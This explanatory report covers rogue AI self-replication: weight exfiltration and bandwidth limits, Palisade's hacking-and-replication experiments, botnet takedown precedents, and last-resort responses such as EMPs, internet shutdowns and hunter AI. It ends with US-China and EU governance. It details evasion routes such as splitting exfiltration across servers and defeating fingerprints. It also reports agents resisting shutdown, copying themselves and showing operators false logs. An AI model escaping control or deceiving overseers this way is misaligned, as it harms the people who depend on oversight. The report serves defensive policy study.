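In 2024, METR, one of the groups that investigated the attack, described how an AI might get that far and called it rogue replication. In this scenario, a model's weights leave the developer, and the copies obtain computing power and money, multiply, and resist attempts to shut them down. Defenders could stop this process at any stage, but it gets harder once the copies have spread.

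Developers have since given replication less weight in their safety policies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues of Palisade Research, 2026) recounts that Anthropic originally required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate on its own. Anthropic reduced replication to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI made replication a research topic, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release. An AI that could spread against real resistance would probably cross the companies' hacking thresholds first, which may make a separate replication threshold less necessary.

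METR's priorities have also changed. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on the overall risk of losing control of leading models and on how well automated monitoring works, while its *Progress Report* (2026) concentrates on what could happen inside the companies. After studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR judged it plausible that agents used there could set up a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents working without people's knowledge) and had a motive to do so. Such agents would already have the weights and the chips, so they could skip the early steps of the 2024 chain. Those steps still matter because the evidence that models can copy themselves has become much stronger.

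### Getting the weights out

Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1,050 gigabytes. A server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the model just fits. At eight bits to a byte, the file is 8,400 gigabits, so sending it at one gigabit a second takes 2 hours 20 minutes.

A developer can make this much slower without harming a text service, because text uses little bandwidth. A server that produces 10,000 words a second, at about six bytes a word, sends only about half a megabit a second. If the developer limited outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, the weights would take 9.7 days to leave, giving the security team that long to notice. The limit has to cover the combined traffic of all the machines that can read the weights. If 100 servers each had their own 10-megabit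 allowance, an AI could send a hundredth of the file from each and finish in 2 hours 20 minutes again. Services that produce video would need a higher limit.

Size also limits where a copy can go. Almost no household or office computer could hold this model, and most of the servers that could are in data centres whose owners are known. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) concludes that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

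Smaller models already weaken that conclusion:

| Model | Size of file | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.05 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,050 GB | 2 hours 20 minutes | 9.7 days |
| Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model Palisade tested | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 26 hours |
| 27 billion parameters, one byte each | 27 GB | 4 minutes | 6 hours |

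A model with 27 billion parameters can run on a single data-centre chip, and Air and colleagues think the best consumer graphics cards could run one too. A large AI might also train a small model to imitate it and send that out instead. The small model would probably be less capable, but far more computers could run it.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Limits on outgoing data make no difference once a developer has published the weights. A website can take down its copy, and the developer can release a corrected version, but neither changes the files that people have already downloaded. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, explains that developers cannot patch weaknesses in weights they no longer host. Users can also disable any separate monitoring and cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

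A car recall works because most owners want their brakes repaired, but a criminal who prefers the old version of a model can keep it, and so can a rogue AI that runs on it. Finding the model on a server is also weak evidence that something is wrong, since many businesses run the same file for ordinary reasons.

The developer therefore has to deal with dangerous abilities before publication. AISI reports early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can prevent a model from learning some of these abilities, but it is unclear how well this works in practice. Publication also helps defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model to analyse the July attack.

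### Finding computers and money

A copy has to rent a computer or break into one. Air and colleagues price a single suitable chip at $1 to $2 an hour, so a small model would need to earn $24 to $48 a day. They price a pair of more powerful chips at $5 to $8 an hour, so eight would cost roughly $480 to $770 a day. The eight-chip server in the example above would probably cost more.

A payment company would hardly notice the smaller sum. The AI might earn it by fraud, which victims would eventually report, or by ordinary work such as programming, which nobody would have reason to report. Identity checks are one obstacle, but AISI's tests suggest they may not remain one. The best models did relatively well on simplified versions of the tasks involved in getting money and computing power, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider.

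Payment firms may be more useful after somebody has found the first copy. They can freeze the account that paid for it and look up what else the account paid for, which could lead investigators to other copies. Cryptocurrency makes this harder, although the exchanges that convert it into ordinary money can often freeze funds too.

Cloud companies are probably in the best position to act. They can stop a rented server within minutes, keep its disk as evidence and check whether the same customer has rented others. But they do not normally inspect what their customers are running, and a rogue AI's use of a server might look much like that of a small business running a chatbot. If the developer supplied a digital fingerprint of the stolen weights, cloud companies could search for exact copies, but changing a single number in the file would defeat that search.

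A copy that breaks into a computer can run there without paying. Stopping it then depends on the owner noticing the intrusion. A company that has bought expensive chips will probably notice unauthorized use of them, though perhaps not during a weekend.

### Whether the copies would multiply

AISI separately tests many of the skills involved in replication. On 11 simplified tasks, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still weak at installing themselves on new computers and at keeping their access, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

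The Palisade experiment, published in May 2026, tested the installation step as part of a complete sequence in which an agent had to break into another computer, copy a model onto it and get the copy running.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
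| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B rather than of themselves, and the 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to those copies. The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine without human intervention.

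The conditions were very favourable, because the researchers had built an easy weakness into every target, given it suitable chips and told the agent where to find it. Nobody was defending the machines. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought even medium monitoring could make the outcome far less frightening, since sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would be very noticeable. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, is more alarmed and says the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

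Air and colleagues accept most of these limitations. They think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Palisade also published a simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Palisade calls this result an upper limit, and The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* notes that the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets.

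The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it. Suppose an attempt takes an hour and succeeds one time in three, roughly as Qwen3.6-27B's did. If defenders remove each copy after two hours, it leaves two-thirds of a successor on average, and the population dies out. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. In that time, a copy could make 240 attempts and leave about 80 successors. But if it needed four days to find each suitable machine, it would make only two or three attempts in that time and leave fewer than one successor on average. Defenders can therefore stop the growth without catching every copy at once, by finding copies sooner or leaving fewer servers exposed.

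All these tests measured whether a model could replicate when told to, not whether it would try on its own. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models tried to copy themselves, usually in response to a particular threat or pressure the researchers had set up. The experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known attacks. A criminal could deliberately start an AI replicating and then lose control of it, so defenders need to prepare for uncontrolled copies even if no AI ever chooses to escape.

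### What takedowns of criminal networks achieved

In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Malicious software has copied itself between computers for decades, and defenders have broken up several large botnets, which are networks of infected machines that criminals control remotely.

| Botnet | Who cooperated | How long it took | What survived |
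|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage internet addresses | About three months from its appearance in November 2008 to a joint response, then years of blocking | Microsoft still found it on 1.7 million computers in late 2011 |
| GameOver Zeus | The FBI, European police forces and security companies | Nearly three years, from 2011 to June 2014 | Infections fell by about a third in six weeks; a new version appeared in July |
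| Emotet | Police and judicial authorities from eight countries | More than two years of investigation before January 2021 | Police deleted it from victims' computers in April; criminals had rebuilt it by November |

Computers infected with Conficker checked a changing list of internet addresses for instructions each day. The defenders worked out the list in advance and registered or blocked the addresses before the criminals could use them. The criminals responded by lengthening the list from 250 addresses a day to 50,000, spread over more than 100 national and other top-level domains. The defenders then needed help from registries worldwide. The defenders mostly kept the criminals from using the network, but could not make owners clean their computers.

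The GameOver Zeus botnet was harder to disrupt because infected machines passed instructions to one another. Investigators obtained court orders and redirected the machines to servers they controlled. The man accused of running the network was never caught. Police seized the control servers of another botnet, Emotet, and used its update system to send infected machines a program that deleted the malware.

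All three operations relied on cutting infected machines off from the people who controlled them. A machine without instructions did little further harm, even if the infection stayed on it for years. The same approach would not work against an AI whose copies carry their own weights, because each copy could decide what to do next. There might also be no one to arrest, and the police could not count on a copy accepting an update that deleted it.

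*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a limited version of such a program, which the researchers built. It used open-weight models running on the machines it had taken over, and it worked out a new attack for each target. Fixing a flaw stops a traditional worm that depends on it, but this worm could look for another flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the worm spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines in an isolated, deliberately vulnerable network over seven days. The researchers did not design it to hide. Dividing a network into separate sections, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords would still block the routes it uses to spread.

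A rogue AI would be easier to fight than a botnet in one respect, because a capable model needs scarce chips, while Conficker could run on millions of ordinary computers. In the worm experiment, machines with such chips could run the model for copies on weaker machines, so defenders might stop many copies by isolating a few powerful computers.

That advantage may not last. In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether small models could spread through cheap internet-connected devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could perform the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed a simplified version. The researchers also ran a fairly large model, slowly, across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes. Cybernews'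 *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* notes that a botnet discovered in 2025 contained more than 1.8 million Android devices. At 15 devices per copy, that would be enough for 120,000 copies, though boxes in different homes would probably work together even more slowly.

Anthropic estimated that a model small enough for cheap devices could have the necessary abilities by the end of 2026, if small models kept improving at the same rate. Critics objected that the tests removed some security steps and that the model directing the process ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Defenders could stop a system like that by switching off the directing model. Anthropic thinks such copies would probably spread slowly.

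Removing the copies may not remove everything they have made. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three agents with competing goals used self-replicating malware against one another. The malware was ordinary software that did not contain the model, so it could run on computers far too weak to host an AI. The clean-up would have to include those computers too.

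If an owner or hosting company refused to help, the police would have to act. They can seize servers and, with a court's permission, redirect traffic or search machines, but usually only within their own country. Palisade's agent reached four countries in less than three hours, while a formal request for evidence from another country can take months. The botnet operations succeeded partly because investigators had years to prepare and could act in several countries on the same day. To stop a rogue AI, governments would need to agree on contacts, powers and procedures beforehand, and practise using them.

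Some governments might still refuse to cooperate, or be unable to find the servers. Gruetzemacher notes that the alternative to coordination is to violate another country's sovereignty. A few slow copies on television boxes might be a tolerable nuisance, as Conficker was. If a highly capable AI were running on large servers in a country that would not cooperate, other governments might consider measures as drastic as shutting down parts of the internet.

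## Last-resort measures against an AI spread across the world

Suppose copies of a rogue AI are running on servers in dozens of countries, several governments cannot or will not shut theirs down, and the AI is about to cause catastrophic harm. Nothing like this has happened, and people disagree about how close we are to it. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, saw the Hugging Face attack as negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue.

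Officials would have little time to compare drastic measures during such an emergency. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) compares three in advance: nuclear explosions in space, a worldwide internet shutdown, and software built to fight the AI. Vermeer chose them because each might reach the whole world and the United States might be able to carry it out quickly and alone. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, he complains that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

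### Nuclear explosions in space

A government might use electromagnetic pulses to destroy the computers a rogue AI runs on. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces such a pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. In 1962, an American test called Starfish Prime detonated a weapon about 250 miles up and put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 900 miles away.

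Vermeer focuses on the first and fastest part of the pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. Longer wires pick up higher voltages, but even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy a small component attached to it.

Most computers are indoors, where the field would be much weaker. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, so the same antenna would pick up only about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry also help, though less. Large data centres may be especially well shielded, and many modern devices have some protection against static shocks. A bigger bomb would not solve this, because beyond a certain size the field hardly gets stronger. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

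The strong part of the field also covers a fairly small area. The pulse generally reaches full strength on the ground only if the weapon explodes less than 100 kilometres up. It may then affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the maximum field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters of the maximum.

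The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. At 100,000 square kilometres per explosion, covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. They could not all happen at once, because each one disturbs the part of the atmosphere that produces the pulse, and nobody knows how long that part would take to recover.

Far fewer explosions would be enough if the government knew which data centres the AI was using. But it could then cut the power to those data centres instead, with much less damage. The pulse is therefore most useful when nobody knows where the AI is, which is also when it takes the most explosions.

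The pulse would also harm people, who might lose the electricity, telephones and computers they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI. A later, slower part of the pulse can cause catastrophic damage to power lines and the equipment connected to them. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover before people did.

Other nuclear powers might also retaliate. The United States would be exploding nuclear weapons over their territory and crippling their infrastructure, which would look like the start of a nuclear war. Warning them first might help if they believed the explanation, but it would undermine the option's main advantage, which is that one country could act alone and at once. A pulse over China, for example, would presumably also end any chance of Chinese help against the AI.

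Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold, especially if the pulses had to cover the world.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown is meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating the copies it already has. It is difficult to carry out because nobody runs the internet as a whole. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 networks, each controlled by one organisation, such as a telephone company or a university. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on. Routers use the announcements to choose a path for each piece of data.

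A few very large networks, called Tier 1 providers, connect most of the others. If they all withdrew their route announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But no published list of these providers exists, and most are probably based outside the United States. Their systems might also treat the sudden change as a fault and automatically reverse it. A capable AI might find its own routes through smaller networks.

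Vermeer thinks the domain name system might be a more manageable target. It works like a telephone directory, translating a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

However, the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Many other computers store the answers to recent lookups, so names would keep working for a while after the root servers stopped, though most lookups would probably fail after a day. Numerical addresses would still work. Few people know their bank's numerical address, but a program can store millions of them, so the shutdown might harm people more than it harms the AI.

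Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough. Networks connect to one another in buildings called exchange points, of which over 1,000 are active. Undersea cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. Thousands of people would have to disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites in many countries. Large companies also have private links that bypass the exchanges, and some traffic travels by satellite. Vermeer believes a complete disconnection would be physically impossible in any useful time, although traffic is concentrated enough that a partial one could slow the internet considerably.

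Slowing the internet would hinder the AI's copying much more than its communication. The 1,050-gigabyte model in the earlier example would need 9.7 days to copy itself at 10 megabits a second. At the same speed, a message of a thousand characters would take less than a thousandth of a second. A partial shutdown might therefore greatly delay new copies of a large model while existing copies kept coordinating. Gruetzemacher also thinks a partial shutdown could disrupt an AI but probably wouldn't stop it from spreading.

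In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, law professor Thinh Nguyen argues that shutting down the whole internet is the only way to guarantee that a kill switch works. The program that connects a model to its tools can be as short as 20 or 30 lines, and if one company cuts off its model, the program can switch to another company's. But if the program uses an open-weight model on the same machine, it can keep running without the internet. A shutdown would cut the agent off from everything else, but someone would still have to find the machine.

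They would have to do so without the internet, while hospitals, banks, traffic systems and the armed forces were also struggling without it. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, even though the internet was still working.

### Software that fights back

Vermeer's third option is to use other software against the AI. His colleague Edward Geist conceived one version, "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. The vermin would have to get into machines the AI controlled and change their own code quickly enough to survive its attempts to remove them.

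The other version is a "hunter/killer AI", which would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It would need to be good at hacking, able to beat an opponent that adapts, and still under human control. Vermeer suspects that nobody could achieve the last two together. A hunter that had to wait for a person to approve each move might be too slow, but letting it act without approval would mean releasing a second powerful AI to deal with the first. The hunter's one advantage would be computing power, because its owners could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI would probably have to steal from many scattered machines.

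Nobody has built either tool for this purpose, so it is hard to judge whether they would work. Their risks are clearer. A program that rewrites itself might drop the instruction telling it when to stop. Vermeer would prefer the vermin to have a kill switch but considers it optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. A hunter might delete a hospital's legitimate copy of an open-weight model, or the rogue AI might take control of the hunter.

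Sending programs to hunt an AI across other people's computers has a small precedent. In 2003, somebody released a worm, later named Welchia, that removed the malicious worm Blaster from people's computers and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Welchia had a built-in expiry date and seems to have been meant to help, but it created so much traffic that it disrupted many networks. A foreign government that found American hunter programs breaking into its computers might also mistake them for an ordinary cyberattack.

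Vermeer suggests first using software to hunt down the AI, then shutting down the internet to contain any surviving copies, and using an electromagnetic pulse only if everything else has failed. Gruetzemacher would contain the AI first and then use the hunter software to neutralise it, because hunting takes time and disconnection stops the harm sooner. However, the software cannot travel across a network that has been switched off. Engineers might get around this by reconnecting one isolated section at a time and sending the software through it before opening the next.

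### Deciding how far to go

Measures this destructive need a rule about when to use them. Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes, with different measures for an AI working against people and for an accident in which AI systems interact badly.

| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre disrupted | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human approval |
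| 1 | Significant restrictions | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in many countries at once, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

He proposes moving to a higher class only when the damage from the incident would roughly match the damage from the response. A Class 2 shutdown would probably disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people. He would therefore reserve it for an imminent threat of humanity losing power over its future, and would require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. He admits that such evidence may not arrive in time.

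The idea of climbing from mild measures to severe ones comes from nuclear strategy, where a small step also warns the opponent, who may then back down. Gruetzemacher's ladder is meant more to keep the response proportionate and settle who has to approve it. When the opponent can copy itself, a warning may be harmful, because each step shows the AI what people are likely to cut off next. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI that has spread beyond one data centre will probably be in many, so officials might have to skip steps, going straight from closing a building to disrupting national networks.

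For accidents, he wants automatic circuit breakers within organisations, countries and eventually the whole world. If a circuit breaker fails, it should disconnect the system. That is sensible for a trading program, but could be dangerous for software a hospital depends on, unless the staff can manage without it.

He considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be a catastrophe, except when people can no longer give or carry out orders. For example, power-station staff might have standing instructions to shut down if they lose contact with the authorities. But a hostile state or an AI could then cause a blackout just by cutting off that contact.

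Containment also has to end eventually, and dormant copies of the AI could then become active again. An AI that had hidden its weights in household devices would know how people had responded to its first attempt. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until engineers have checked them, and lifting the measures separately. For example, engineers could restore power while keeping the networks off, so that any copy that restarted couldn't contact the others. Officials would be under great pressure to hurry, because if the AI showed no activity, each extra week of disconnection would seem to cause harm for no reason.

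### Cutting power to one region

Vermeer says a regional power cut, which is much narrower than a pulse, is the better choice when officials know roughly where the AI is. He told USA Today that stopping an AI in a single building "could be trivially easy", since someone could pull the plug or block its internet access.

A regional power cut would do serious but limited damage. Stix and colleagues, in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), value the electricity people lose in a long blackout at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. A region that uses 5,000 megawatts would lose 60,000 megawatt-hours in a 12-hour cut, worth $600 million to $900 million. If the power stayed off for a month while people searched for every copy of the AI, the loss at the same rate would be $36 billion to $54 billion. That is probably too low, because food, water and medicine would run short.

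In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) treat cutting off grid power as the last of six steps. The first five are monitoring, revoking the agent's credentials, stopping the model, closing the data centre and disconnecting its networks. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on known hardware.

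In their example, a company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them. It shows the company false logs, so nobody there notices. The original developer cannot stop the agent because it has no control over the adapted model.

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) concludes that American officials could not legally cut power to a rogue AI quickly, because electricity law makes no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. A court could probably order a shutdown eventually, but the AI might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

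Cutting power from the grid may also fail because data centres have backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their connection to the grid. A regional blackout could therefore cut power to homes without stopping the AI. The company that runs the data centre can also switch off its generators and batteries, so its cooperation is more useful than control of the grid. But Vermeer points out that a shutdown would expose the company to lawsuits and angry customers. If it faces no liability for leaving the AI running, it may have little reason to act.

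According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch can work only if people recognise the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Cutting the power can't undo what the AI has already done, such as giving false instructions that people have acted on.

Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug would probably fail if the agent could move faster than officials could find it and issue an order. A regional cut is therefore much more useful for stopping an AI from spreading across the world than for stopping one that has already spread.

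### What to prepare if no measure is reliable

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably stop an AI that has already spread worldwide. He considers counter-AI more likely to work than the other two options, but also highly speculative.

A measure that often fails can still be worth trying if it does little harm. Stuart Russell's guess was that switching off the internet would cost tens of trillions of dollars. Suppose it costs $30 trillion and has a one in ten chance of stopping the AI. To justify that, the AI would have to threaten more than $300 trillion of damage, over two years of the whole world's economic output. A 12-hour regional power cut that costs $750 million and has the same chance of success would be worthwhile against a threat of $7.5 billion. (The one in ten is invented, and the calculation assumes that a failed attempt leaves people no worse placed to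 try something else, which is doubtful for a pulse.)

So the unreliability of these measures is a much stronger argument against the global ones than the local ones. It also makes early action more valuable, because a government that waits for certainty may have only the global measures left.

Vermeer's result depends partly on his looking only at what one country could do at short notice. He expects that governments that had planned together would have better options, including quick local and national shutdowns. His paper is a preliminary study, and he asks for more research on other methods. His result doesn't mean that governments shouldn't plan for an escaped AI.

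*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists some capabilities such a plan would need, including ways to find the hardware a rogue AI is using, to slow its spread, and to stop failures from cascading through markets, power grids and supply chains. Finding the hardware seems the most urgent, since a local shutdown is impossible without it. A government could start with a register of large data centres, a contact at each who is reachable at any hour, and a clear legal power to order a shutdown that includes the backup generators. These steps would cost little compared with any of Vermeer's three options, but they would do little about copies on small or hidden machines. For an AI that could survive on such machines, Vermeer concludes that people must prevent the situation from arising.

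## What existing agreements and laws require

Preventing a rogue AI from spreading around the world would take rules that more than one country follows. The strongest existing rules on advanced AI come from the European Union and apply to companies, including foreign ones that sell in Europe. The United States and China have made each other only loose political promises. Nothing in the table requires any government to let another inspect its AI facilities.

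| Commitment | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments, politically | Hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Both governments, by the American account | Keep humans involved in major military actions | Nobody | Nothing specified |
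| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | The auditor and an official chosen by the president | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal from the market |
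| Council of Europe convention on AI | Countries that ratify it | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National bodies and meetings of the member countries | No fixed penalty |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Assess the evidence and discuss it | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
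| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Similar duties, with faster reporting | State officials | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to make the talks a continuing dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents it alongside the text from China's State Council.

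The two texts are nearly identical. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the governments agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese text refers to AI throughout. Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

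Neither text defines an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Even under that proposal, it is unclear whether an AI that had escaped from a laboratory but not yet done any damage would qualify, though a warning would be most useful at that point. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

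In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. But he gave no start date for the channel and no details of how officials would handle an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) points out.

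A channel like this could still help a lot. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise were unsure who was attacking, and an early call from Beijing might spare American officials that doubt, if they believed it. But the call also depends on somebody in Beijing knowing what has happened. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, and until then Washington would have had nothing to report. The channel therefore needs domestic rules that require developers to report such incidents to their governments quickly.

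Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the US-China AI dialogue comes under the two countries' trade talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The two governments already meet regularly for trade talks, which probably made the dialogue easier to start. But their trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and they extended it by only two months. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could end too. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which might give them a second way to communicate in an emergency.

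The United States and China held the first session of their AI talks in September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the discussion did not include controls on chip exports, one of the strongest means of influence American officials have. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next session.

### What the leaders said about military AI

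Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

VOA reports that this agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. The leaders did sign up to a written joint declaration with President Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

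The Chinese account is also more general than Bessent's. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry described an aim of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but mentioned no limits on military systems. This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

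"Involved" could mean that a commander approves an operation once and lets an AI choose hundreds of targets, or that a commander confirms every strike. Bessent did not say which he meant. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be hard because a weapon looks much the same from outside whether or not a person approved the shot.

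If both countries kept the promise strictly, it would reduce the damage an AI could do with weapons its own government had given it, but it would not address an AI that broke into a power company, or the civilian laboratories where the incidents of 2026 began.

### What companies have promised

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

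An outside auditor could be a real improvement. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring. But an auditor has to persuade the company to act on what it finds, and the companies can presumably leave the accord when they like.

The US government already has some binding powers, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. But Congress wrote those controls to keep technology from foreigners, not to stop an AI that has gone wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress has not passed, would create a power to stop such an AI.

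### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most demanding law that applies to the leading developers. It has special rules for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". These rules apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the serious risks they could pose in Europe, keep them secure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

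Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

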